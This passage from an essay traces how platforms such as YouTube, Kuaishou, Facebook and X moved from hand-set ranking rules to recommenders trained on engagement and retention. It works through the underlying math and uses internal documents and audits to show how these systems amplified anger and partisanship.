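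Seaver could draw a reply from his sources. He reads Mason as saying that agency circulates among hunter, trap and prey, rather than the hunter's will simply passing through the trap into the animal. A bear trap, for example, fails if the bear does not play its part. In a footnote, Seaver quotes Rey Chow and Julian Rohrhuber, who argue that once an animal has entered the trap, the hunter can no longer dictate the terms of the encounter alone. On this view, it is unsurprising when a recommender produces results that no designer chose.

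This reply is good on authorship but weaker on learning. The bear moves in a way that the hunter foresaw. If it does something else, it escapes and the trap stays the same. Gell himself thought traps very unequal. He contrasted them with the chase, in which hunter and victim act and react on equal terms, and compared the trapper to God or the fates. A recommender that adjusts after every skip somewhat resembles the chase, although only the recommender has a record of every previous pursuit.

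Rakova and Chowdhury show that the metaphor can include learning if someone adds it. They combine Seaver's trap with a model of feedback loops by Jiang and colleagues. At step t, a recommender Θₜ (theta) shows a user some items, aₜ. She responds with clicks, cₜ, which depend on her interests at that moment, μₜ (mu). Then both sides change:

Θₜ₊₁ depends on Θₜ, aₜ and cₜ

μₜ₊₁ depends on μₜ, aₜ and cₜ

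Mason's trap lacks what the first line describes. The second line allows recommendations to change what the user wants. Rakova and Chowdhury point out that the equations fit two descriptions equally well, one in which the user supervises the recommender and one in which the recommender supervises the user. This is close to Seaver's idea of circulating agency. But their analysis is theoretical and deals with one user at a time, so it does not show how strong either effect is on a real service.

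Seaver's article already described most of this loop. A user who stays leaves more traces in the logs, the traces provide more data for recommendations, and developers use them to design systems that will elicit still more traces. Mike played the hits to newcomers because he needed them to stay long enough to produce the data that would let Willow personalize their music. Of the three critics, only Seaver says plainly that behaviour goes back into the system as data. If he had classed recommenders with machine learners as well as with baskets, he would have had to say more about what the system does with that data.

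### Computing Taste

Seaver expanded the research into a book, *Computing Taste* (2022). In an interview published by CaMP Anthropology (2024), Seaver told Gillespie that the book starts from the idea that engineers' theories about culture matter to how their algorithms work, and tries to find out what those theories are. Sag, in *Book Review* (2024), summarizes the first part of the story as a change of rationale, from helping people with too much music to capturing them, and attributes the change to commercial pressure.

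The book shifts the comparison from traps that kill animals to enclosures that keep them. Billesbach (2024), reviewing it in *Radical Philosophy*, mentions comparisons with reindeer pastoralists in Finland as well as with indigenous trappers. Pleasants (2024), in *The Humans and Algorithms of Music Recommendation*, quotes Seaver's explanation that the makers of recommenders, like the herders, do not wish to destroy their prey: "They want to keep them around and grow their numbers." Herding fits a subscription service much better than killing prey does. It also fits learning better, because a herder who keeps the same animals for years can adjust the enclosure to their behavior. Pleasants adds that a designer who wants listeners to "hang around" has to model different kinds of listener, since some are happy with familiar songs and others want new ones.

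The book has a chapter on machine learning, which the article had set aside. According to Pleasants, it covers programs that detect musical genre. Engineers choose what to feed into the program and then "tune" it until its outputs match what they expect to hear. Their own listening also changes as they strain to hear what the program might be responding to. Huang (2024), in *Nick Seaver, Computing Taste*, makes the related point that the spaces in which neural networks place similar songs close together mean nothing until somebody interprets them. Seaver is therefore well aware of learned systems. But the target in the genre example is a correct label, and the chapter on captivation comes two chapters earlier, even though a program that learns for itself what keeps people listening belongs to both subjects.

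The book goes further than the article on authorship. Huang reports that developers appear in it as "gardeners" and "park rangers", who have limited control over systems that keep evolving as new data come in. They write the code, yet they cannot fully interpret the resulting models and find them unpredictable, much as ordinary users do. The metaphor describes a learned system well, because a gardener decides what to plant and where but not how each plant will grow. It is also comfortable for developers, because it draws attention to what they cannot control, although they can still intervene when they see a system causing harm.

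In the podcast interview, Seaver describes a routine that gave engineers more influence than the gardening metaphor implies. An engineer who had changed a playlist algorithm would type in a favourite artist and listen to whether the results made sense. Engineers called this a sniff test, and Seaver estimates that they ran perhaps a hundred for every test with users. It only worked with music that the engineer already knew. Sniff tests could have come before retention tests, although the practice seems to conflict with Mike's boast that Willow had measured every change for its effect on retention. If engineers discarded the versions that sounded wrong to them, and the company then chose among the rest by retention, the resulting system would reflect the engineers' taste as well as the listeners' habits. Seaver is confident about the practice only for 2014 and says he doesn't know how common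 it is now.

Reviewers generally liked that *Computing Taste* does not treat developers as villains. CASTAC's anthropology blog (2023) praised it for challenging conventional stories about "evil" algorithms, and Pleasants praised it for presenting earnest people who care about music while still criticizing them. According to a review in the *International Journal of Music Business Research*, the book closes with an interview in which the founder of Whisper looks back on the company's power to shape taste and is somewhat unsure whether it was a good idea.

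Huang thinks Seaver does not distinguish enough between developers, since a chief executive may see things differently from an engineer or a product manager. This affects the evidence for captivation, because Mike was a senior manager when he talked about getting people hooked, and an engineer working on genre labels might have described the system's purpose differently. Huang also thinks music may be a special case. Feedback probably does work differently there. Willow's listeners do not make the songs, so a change in what Willow favours reaches musicians slowly, if at all. On a social media feed, users write the posts, and someone whose angry post does well can write another the same evening.

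Music services were also less powerful during the fieldwork than they later became. Seaver recalls that around 2010 people laughed at the idea that a recommender knew anyone's taste, and that developers mostly thought of their systems as neat. They were not designing something that all of a person's music would pass through. By the time he was promoting the book, critics worried that recommenders worked too well.

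## 2012 to 2026: How platforms trained recommenders on engagement

Facebook confirmed the end of EdgeRank in August 2013, the year after Bucher's article came out. Lars Backstrom, who managed the engineers responsible for ranking the News Feed, told MarTech for its article *EdgeRank Is Dead* that the model now had close to 100,000 weights and that staff had not used the name EdgeRank for about two and a half years. A person can choose one weight for a comment and another for a like, but not 100,000 of them, so engineers have a program fit the weights to records of what people did.

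The date when staff stopped using a name is weak evidence of when the software changed. But Bernstein and colleagues' remark about estimating each viewer's likely response suggests that learned predictions were in use by 2012. The earlier date of 2011 depends on Backstrom's recollection.

That same month Facebook also described how it judged a change to the feed called "story bumping", which moved posts that a user had not scrolled down to see back up the feed. Under EdgeRank's time decay, these posts had sunk. In a test, likes, comments and shares on friends' posts rose by 5 per cent, and people read 70 per cent of the stories available to them, up from 57 per cent.

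A year earlier, YouTube had switched the target for its suggestions from clicks to viewing time. Targeting clicks had favoured videos with misleading thumbnails. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a lurid thumbnail, and 100 people click on it but leave after 20 seconds on average. The second looks dull, and only 40 people click on it, but they stay for an average of four minutes. The first video ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by viewing time, with a total of 9,600 seconds compared with 2,000.

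*YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a page by OutlierKit, which sells software to video makers, dates YouTube's discovery of this problem to 2011. In March 2012 YouTube began to favour viewing time in its suggestions, and in October it did the same in search. It told creators about both changes. In a 2021 post, YouTube recalled that views, the previous target, had immediately fallen by 20 per cent.

### A network that estimates viewing time

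A company that wants to increase watch time still has to estimate how long each person will watch a given video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) described how YouTube did this with two neural networks. The first selected a few hundred candidate videos by predicting from a person's history which video they would watch next. The second ranked those candidates.

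YouTube trained the ranking network on impressions, or occasions when it had shown someone a video. For each impression, YouTube logged what it knew about the person and the video, whether the person clicked, and how long they watched. Engineers could have trained the network to predict clicks with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It produces a score z for each impression, and eᶻ is the model's estimate of the odds of a click. If N impressions have identical inputs and k of them led to clicks, the best estimate of the odds is k / (N − k), the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without a click.

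YouTube's engineers changed one thing. They gave every clicked impression a weight equal to the time the person watched, and every other impression a weight of 1. Call the viewing times T₁ to Tₖ, in seconds, and their sum T. If p is the number the model assigns as the "probability" of a click, training now tries to minimise

−T log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

The minimum is where the slope is zero, which requires T / p = (N − k) / (1 − p). Rearranging gives the new odds:

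p / (1 − p) = T / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N gives

odds = (T / N) × 1 / (1 − k/N)

T / N is the average viewing time per impression, counting impressions without a click as zero, and this is the expected viewing time that YouTube wanted. The other factor depends only on the click rate, k/N. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* expands it as 1 + k/N + (k/N)² and so on, which is very close to 1 when few people click. Therefore eᶻ approximates the expected viewing time in seconds, although nobody trained the network to predict a number of seconds. The software calculates eᶻ for each candidate when a user opens YouTube.

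If 1,000 impressions produce 20 clicks averaging 300 seconds each, the true figure is 6,000 / 1,000 = 6 seconds per impression. The model's odds are 6,000 / 980, or about 6.12, which is 2 per cent too high.

The odds become a worse approximation of expected viewing time as people click more, which can change the order of the list. If one in ten people clicks on a video and stays for 300 seconds, its expected viewing time is 30 seconds and its odds are 30 / 0.9, or 33.3. If four in ten click on another and stay for 70 seconds, its expected viewing time is 28 seconds, but its odds are 28 / 0.6, or 46.7, so it would rank first. This would seldom matter on a home page where people ignore most of what they see.

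Engineers' choice of weight affected which videos did well. With viewing time as the weight, one viewer who spends ten minutes on a lecture adds as much to the training total as ten viewers who each finish a one-minute clip. Weighting by the share of the video watched would have favored the clip. Engineers could choose either weight without having any opinion about lectures. Covington and Adams also reported that the final ranking formula was generally a simple function of expected viewing time, and that YouTube kept tuning it through live A/B tests.

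### Learning from what a viewer does next

The 2016 ranking network counted only the minutes a viewer spent on a video after one impression. If she gave up on the video after a minute but found something through it that kept her on YouTube all evening, the video got credit for one minute. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a system that could give the video credit for the whole evening. The new system generated candidate videos, and a separate ranking model still decided their final order. Covington worked on both the 2016 and 2018 systems.

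REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly. In YouTube's version, the policy turns a user's history into a list of numbers called her state, and then assigns each of millions of videos a probability of being the next recommendation. For each recommendation in the log, training adjusts the policy's internal values in the direction

Rₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the user's state at step t, aₜ is the video shown, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to that video. ∇ (the gradient) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. Rₜ is the discounted total of the rewards from that step on, and it determines how far the values move. These shifts raise the expected total reward when averaged over recommendations the policy itself has made.

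For example, a policy might give each of two videos a 0.5 probability of being shown, calculated from one score per video. Suppose it shows the first, and the viewer watches for four minutes. With a step size of 0.1, the first video's score rises by 0.2 and the other's falls by 0.2, so the first video's probability rises to about 0.60. If the viewer had watched for one minute, it would have risen only to about 0.52.

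The total can include minutes the viewer spends on other videos. Suppose one recommendation brings three minutes of viewing, after which the viewer closes the app. Another brings one minute, then two more videos of five minutes each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second recommendation scores 1 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 9.55, against 3 for the first. The 2016 method would have given the second a score of 1. Training does not test whether the recommendation caused the later viewing. It relies on coincidences averaging out over a very large number of users.

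Chen and colleagues call their goal long-term satisfaction, but when they set up the problem, they treat signals such as clicks and viewing time as indicators of it. Seaver found that developers of music services made the same inference, but here the measure is part of the training procedure.

### Correcting for what the old system showed

The formula assumes that the policy being trained made the recommendations, but at YouTube it usually had not. Engineers collected data every few hours and updated the policy many times before releasing a new version, and most of the logs came from other recommenders that they did not control. Programs that learn to play games can generate fresh data by playing against themselves, but a recommender can observe a reward only by recommending something to a real person.

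Suppose an older recommender made 1,000 recommendations, 900 of a cooking video and 100 of a chess video. People watched the cooking video for two minutes on average and the chess video for three. The chess video is better by this measure, but the log contains 1,800 minutes of cooking and 300 of chess. A new policy trained on this log without correcting for how often the older recommender showed each video would learn to recommend the cooking video.

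Chen and colleagues multiply each entry by the ratio π / β, where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the video and β (beta) is the old system's. If the new policy currently gives each video a probability of 0.5, each cooking entry gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each chess entry gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The weighted totals are 1,000 minutes for cooking and 1,500 for chess, the expected viewing times if the new policy made 1,000 recommendations itself. YouTube had no record of β for most of its recommenders, so a second output of the same network estimated it from the logs of which videos they chose.

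These ratios can become very large. If the old system had shown the chess video once in 1,000 times, that entry would count 500 times, and one viewer's mood could determine what the policy learned. A full correction is worse because it multiplies the ratios for a whole sequence of recommendations. A policy twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten videos would give that session a weight of 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, which adds a small bias but makes training much steadier. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) returns to multiplying ratios over several steps, so engineers were still working on the problem in July 2026.

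*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also summarises simulations by Chen and colleagues. In one, ten items had rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy showed the worst items most often. Without the correction, the new policy settled on probabilities proportional to each item's reward multiplied by how often the old policy had shown it, which gives the two middle items nearly 14 per cent each and the best item less than 5 per cent. With the correction, the new policy found the best item.

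That success caused another problem, because YouTube shows several videos at once and a policy that puts all its probability on the best video has nothing useful for second place. The "top-K" correction in the title, where K is the number of places, multiplies the shift towards a video by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, where π is the video's probability. This reduces the shift towards videos that are already likely to appear. With two places, a video with a probability of 0.1 gets a multiplier of 1.8, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.2. In a second simulation, where one item was worth 10, another 9 and the rest 1, the standard correction chose the best item almost every time, while the top-K version divided its probability roughly 60 to 40 between the best two.

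YouTube then tested the changes on its users. The survey reports a threefold change in recommendations in a live A/B test of the standard correction against no correction. Chen and colleagues report further gains in what they call long-term satisfaction in live tests, including a gain from the top-K version. Each improved system became the control for the next test, so the gains can't be added together. The tests show that a reinforcement learning policy was choosing videos for real viewers by 2018.

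The change in method also changed how the software modelled users. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, point out that matrix factorization assumes that people's preferences are fixed, so the model does not account for recommendations that alter someone's taste. Reinforcement learning treats the user as a state that can change from one step to the next. If a recommendation gives someone a taste for longer videos, the extra minutes count towards the system's reward, even if no engineer considered that possibility.

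### Kuaishou trains on the next visit

Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trained a recommender using the time until a viewer returned, a different signal from viewing time. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as one of the first to optimise retention directly in short video. Kuaishou judged itself by its number of daily users, which depends on how many return.

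Each time the app requests more videos, several models score every candidate, and the app shows the six with the highest combined scores. Eight models predict the main responses: viewing time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. The policy chooses the eight weights in the value model, each between 0 and 4, rather than the videos themselves. It can choose new weights at every request, so a predicted comment might count for much more in the morning than in the evening, even for the same user.

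The main signal for training is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Training tries to make the discounted sum of these gaps as small as possible:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the wait after the first session, and T₂ is the wait after the second. The discount factor, γ, is 0.95 and applies only between sessions. If it also applied at each request within a session, the first of 50 requests would get less than 8 per cent of the credit or blame for the user's return.

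Return times are a poor training signal for several reasons. A user may stay away because of a holiday, or come back because of news unrelated to the app. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual wait by the wait that another model predicts, so lower scores are better. A user who returns after 12 hours scores 0.5 if the predicted wait was 24 hours and 1.5 if it was 8. Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so the engineers train a separate policy for them. Because return times are known only hours or days later, the engineers also give less weight to logged choices that the current policy is much more likely to make than the old one was.

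The engineers still trained the policy on engagement within the session, which they measured by adding the seconds of viewing to the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. They gave this sum the same weight in training as the return time, and a like added as much to it as one more second of viewing. A policy could therefore improve its training score by keeping people watching longer as well as by bringing them back sooner.

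Cai and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, built from a public set of Kuaishou data. They compared it with the cross-entropy method, a standard automatic search that tries many sets of weights, keeps the best and then tries others close to them. With that search, the simulated users returned after 2.036 days on average. A simple version of the new method, trained only on return times, reduced the average to 1.961 days, and the full version reduced it to 1.892. About half of the improvement came from training on return times and the rest from the added techniques. A version that considered only the next return reduced the average only to 2.001 days.

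The company then divided its real users at random between the two methods and followed them for more than 100 days. The difference grew slowly until about day 80, then rose sharply and levelled off. Users given the new method opened the app 0.45 per cent more often. Their group also had 0.2 per cent more daily users, and its retention was 0.053 per cent higher the next day and 0.063 per cent higher after seven days.

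The effects on one person are tiny, since someone who would have opened the app 1,000 times opened it four or five more times. But a 0.2 per cent gain gives the company 2,000 extra people a day for every million, and Cai and colleagues say that even half that gain would be statistically significant on a platform of this size. The result doesn't show how a learned policy compares with hand-chosen weights, because the older method already set the weights automatically.

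### Learned parts and chosen weights

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou among the companies that still used a formula to combine predictions. Kuaishou's formula was itself partly learned, since a learned policy chose its weights. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced YouTube's formula with a ranking function that learns from later rewards, and they say it is fully in use.

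Their function assumes that a viewer looks down the list and, at each video, clicks, moves on or gives up. It ranks each video by

c / (c + q) × L

where c is the chance that she clicks on the video when she reaches it and q is the chance that she gives up there. L is the "lift", the future reward if she clicks minus the future reward if she leaves the list. The subtraction matters because someone who leaves the home page may still search for something. If a click leads to ten minutes of viewing but she would have found eight elsewhere, the lift is only two.

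Suppose video A has a 0.10 chance of a click, a 0.10 chance of making a viewer give up, and a lift of ten minutes. It scores 0.5 × 10 = 5. Video B has the same chance of a click, a 0.02 chance of making her give up, and a lift of seven minutes, so it scores about 5.8. B goes first, even though a click on it adds less time, because she is less likely to give up before reaching the second video. Showing B first yields an average of 1.58 minutes, compared with 1.56 for showing A first.

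The software also occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list to see what happens. Engineers choose a primary objective and set minimum levels for the others. The program then adjusts the weights to meet those levels while changing the primary objective as little as possible. Wu and colleagues explain that before this, they often had to search for new weights whenever they changed the model.

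As of 2023, X was the best place to see weights that people set. That spring the company, then still called Twitter, published much of its ranking code, with documentation that listed a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 75, and a report to the moderators minus 369. A 1 per cent chance of a reply therefore added as much to a post's score as a 27 per cent chance of a like. These weights were partly the result of measurement, although they looked like a statement of editorial values. According to the documentation, staff had first set them so that each kind of response contributed about equally on average, and had since adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

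The code that xAI released in January 2026 still scores posts on X with a weighted sum of predicted responses, but the predictions now come from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The transformer uses a person's recent actions to predict the probability of each response to a post, including blocking or muting its author. The company says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules. The release names the weights but omits their values, so readers can't tell whether a reply is still worth 27 likes.

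| System | Fitted to behaviour | Set by people |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranking, 2016 | Expected viewing time for each impression | One unit of weight per second watched; choice of final formula |
| YouTube candidates, 2018 | Probability of recommending each video | Which behaviour counts as reward; the discount |
| Kuaishou, 2023 | Eight predictions and the weights on them | Return time as the main reward; equal weight for engagement in the session |
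| YouTube ranking, 2024 | Clicks, abandonment, later rewards and the balance between objectives | The primary objective; minimum levels for the others |
| X, January 2026 | Probability of each response to a post | Which responses enter the sum; their weights, perhaps with the help of tests |

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that reinforcement learning methods remain largely experimental and that companies have not yet deployed them widely. This may well be true of most companies, because few have enough users to detect an effect of 0.05 per cent. It is doubtful as a description of what most people see, though, since engineers at YouTube and Kuaishou report using reinforcement learning on very large services.

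De Pasquale and colleagues say that most recommenders mainly optimise engagement. They describe a standard design for finding candidate items, which descends from the matrix factorization Netflix adopted. One neural network produces a list of numbers for the user and another produces a list for the item, so the lists can also reflect a person's location or the words in a video's title.

*Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) still describes the 2016 weighting method as commonly used, and tests a replacement that predicts viewing time directly. The replacement uses the Tweedie distribution, which suits viewing records because they contain many zeros and a wide spread of positive values. In a live A/B test, it raised both viewing time and revenue. The replacement was meant to improve the estimate of viewing time, which remained the target.

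Companies do consider factors other than engagement. For example, the value model that Brown reproduces includes a penalty for clickbait. YouTube has also tried to change how it values watch time. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that it had introduced two new internal measures of video performance, but that staff were still deciding how the new approach would work.

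YouTube later responded by asking a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, according to a post that OutlierKit quotes. Only time spent watching videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so another model predicts their ratings. YouTube thus used predicted star ratings, which Netflix had moved away from, to correct the behavioural measures that had replaced them. The surveys supplement the other measures, and OutlierKit says that YouTube still counts plain viewing time.

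### What each critic could have known

| Critic's evidence | Public at the time | Public later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Bucher: screenshots from 2011, article in 2012 | Outline of EdgeRank, from April 2010 | Its replacement by machine learning, confirmed in August 2013; the actual weights, never |
| Gillespie: draft in 2012, chapter in 2014 | Netflix Prize methods; Twitter's description of Trends; YouTube's change to viewing time in 2012 | YouTube's method of training on viewing time, in 2016; Twitter's thresholds for Trends, never |
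| Seaver: fieldwork from 2011 to 2016, article in 2019 | Netflix's use of retention, from 2012; YouTube's ranking network, from 2016 | Kuaishou's training on return visits, in 2023; the code of the company he calls Willow, never |

Bucher's mistake is the easiest to excuse, because the formula she analysed was the most detailed public description of the feed, and Facebook did not correct it until the year after she published.

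Gillespie had more evidence to draw on. YouTube told creators about its switch to viewing time in the year he released his draft, and the Netflix Prize had made learned recommendation famous three years before. Facebook's statement of August 2013 also came before the chapter appeared in print, though perhaps too late for him to use. He could have known that YouTube was trying to rank videos by viewing time, but not how it did so.

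Seaver drew on his fieldwork, and by the time his article came out, there was also a public account of how YouTube had trained a network on viewing time. But YouTube is a video service, and he was writing mainly about music companies whose code remains private. On retention, the published record of the time gave him little reason to go beyond what developers had told him. Kuaishou's engineers published their account of training on return visits four years after his article.

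## 2018 to 2026: Evidence on effects that designers did not choose

Leaving learned optimization out of an account of recommenders matters if readers then expect the wrong effects. When people curate a feed by criteria, a critic should be able to trace an unwelcome result to a rule or a category. In 2009, for example, a single wrong label explained why books had gone missing on Amazon. Gillespie's advice to look for the human choices behind the mechanism suits such cases.

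A system trained to optimize an objective can produce effects that nobody programmed. Suppose a company ranks posts by how many comments its model expects, and people comment most on insults. The model will rank insults higher, even though a critic who reads the code will find no rule about them. Banning the ten most common insults may change little, because the model can still promote posts that provoke people in other ways. Users and creators may also change their behaviour in response to the feed, and the model is then trained on that new behaviour.

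Weights set by hand can also have unintended effects. EdgeRank's weight for comments, for example, gave companies a reason to start political arguments. An unintended effect therefore does not by itself show that a system learns. It is more useful to know where the effect came from and what happened when staff tried to remove it.

### Points for meaningful interaction

In late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. Metz, a CNN Business reporter who saw internal charts of the decline, writes that the company decided that December to respond by ranking the News Feed by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and launched the change early in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason in public. He said that research had found passive viewing to be worse for people's well-being than contact with friends and family, and that he expected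 the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed the change for the Wall Street Journal from internal documents. Facebook measured the change's success in points. A like earned one point, while a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook valued reactions above likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression.

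BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that autumn. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled to find an audience. If every comment had counted as significant, at 30 points each, the comments alone would have earned 480,000 points before any multiplier, as many as 480,000 likes. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which also draws on leaked documents, puts a comment at 15 to 30 points depending on its length. At 15 points each, the comments would have earned 240,000 points.

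Peretti had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the ranking, but Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions. They found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage, and that false, toxic and violent posts were unusually common among reshared material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had become worse.

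The change largely worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances.

The evidence about politics is weaker than the evidence about comments. The parties were describing their own conduct, and an algorithm is a convenient excuse for attacking opponents. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The clashes might explain much of that rise. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before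 the platform existed. That is true of some countries, but it does not address whether the change made the divisions worse.

### Which description fits Facebook's change

Facebook's points fit the description of a feed curated by criteria, because people at the company decided that a comment was worth 30 likes. BuzzFeed's staff could have traced part of their complaint to that decision, and a critic who followed Gillespie's rule would have found the same cause from the list of points alone.

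Facebook gave points for comments, not for racial conflict, so the list does not explain why arguments about race did better than posts about animals. The ranking had to estimate which posts would get comments, and a model fitted to past responses can learn that a certain kind of post starts arguments without having a category for such posts. Learned optimization can be expected to produce this sort of result. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, and that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

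The parties' turn to negative posts fits both descriptions, since people adapt to any rule they can discover. It becomes a loop through the data only if engineers then retrain the models on responses to the nastier posts. The documents describe the posts but not the retraining, although Facebook had been fitting its ranking to users' behaviour for years by then.

Facebook staff tried several remedies. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Others focused on a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares, whom the user might never have met, would comment on it or share it. Early tests suggested that weakening this prediction for posts about politics and health reduced the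 spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo of April 2020, he was open to a test but would not launch the change if it lowered MSI by much. Responsibility for the effect is clearer from this point. Angry reshares could have become prominent in 2018 without anyone intending it, but by 2020 staff had described the problem and a remedy to Zuckerberg, and he had made the remedy conditional on the measure that had caused the problem. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

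Facebook also revised its points. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that reactions were worth between zero and two points by September 2020. *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post summarizing a press report, adds that Facebook eventually cut the value of an angry reaction to zero and that engagement did not change. This does not show that people then saw fewer angry posts, because angry people can also write comments, which still earned points.

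Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list other internal notes on the same problem in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. One describes a plan to stop bullying and "engagement bait" from counting towards MSI, and in another, staff ask whether a comment consisting of a sticker deserves fewer points. In these notes, staff were writing criteria to exclude results that their objective had encouraged. An outsider who found the exclusions in the code would be right to call them curation, but she would struggle to make sense of them without knowing the objective.

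"Is Ranking Good?", a May 2018 presentation by a Facebook employee in the same collection, argued that ranking makes weak friendships almost no burden, because users rarely see posts from friends whose interests they don't share. People therefore accept more friend requests, and may become less willing to post anything personal to the larger audience that results. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, it applies to EdgeRank as much as to its successors, because any ranking that hides dull posts makes it easier to stay friends with the people who write them.

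### What Twitter's ranking selected

Facebook compared ranked feeds with unranked ones. Cameron and colleagues quote the "Is Ranking Good?" presentation as reporting that usage and engagement fell at once wherever the company turned ranking off. That result concerns how much people use a feed, not which kinds of post the ranking favours. Outside researchers have compared the posts themselves on Twitter (now X). For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, while covering the page so that they could not read it yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed.

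Participants then saw all the tweets, usually about 20, in random order and without knowing which list each came from. For every tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also rated how partisan each political tweet was, and said whether it expressed hostility towards the other side and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and method of analysis.

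The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings of the most recent tweets varied. A difference of 0.5 means the average rating moved by half of that spread.

| Ranked tweets compared with most recent | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

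The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. They made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. The researchers also asked GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets, and its ratings were broadly similar.

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than political tweets shown only because they were recent. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Together, these findings suggest that time on the site is a poor measure of what people want. Milli and colleagues interpret them as a gap between what people respond to and what they choose on reflection. Surveys are also an imperfect measure of what people would choose on reflection, since some people may be embarrassed to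 admit that they enjoy a fight.

The audit compared lists of tweets without examining the software, so it would have found the same pattern if an engineer had written a rule favouring angry words. The weights that Twitter published that spring make such a rule unlikely, because they applied to predicted responses and favoured replies heavily over likes. Angry tweets probably ranked well because they drew more of the responses that the weights favoured. Confirming this would require lowering the weight for replies and checking whether fewer angry tweets appeared.

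One of the researchers' predictions, that the ranked tweets would make readers happier and less angry, failed. They had reasoned that platforms choose between versions of a ranking by testing which one brings people back, and that pleasant feelings would bring people back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Even specialists who knew what kind of objective a platform pursued could not predict from it which emotions the system would favour.

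Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the same tweets, ranking first the ones that the person had said they wanted. These lists were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and the lists contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as Twitter's did. Ranking by stated preference is a simple rule, but it too had an effect that nobody had designed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side.

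The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study examined only one period. The ranking also influenced the comparison list, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and people who post may already have learned to write what it ranks highly. Both effects would make the two lists more alike, so the audit may understate the total effect of the ranking.

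### When an experiment finds no change in attitudes

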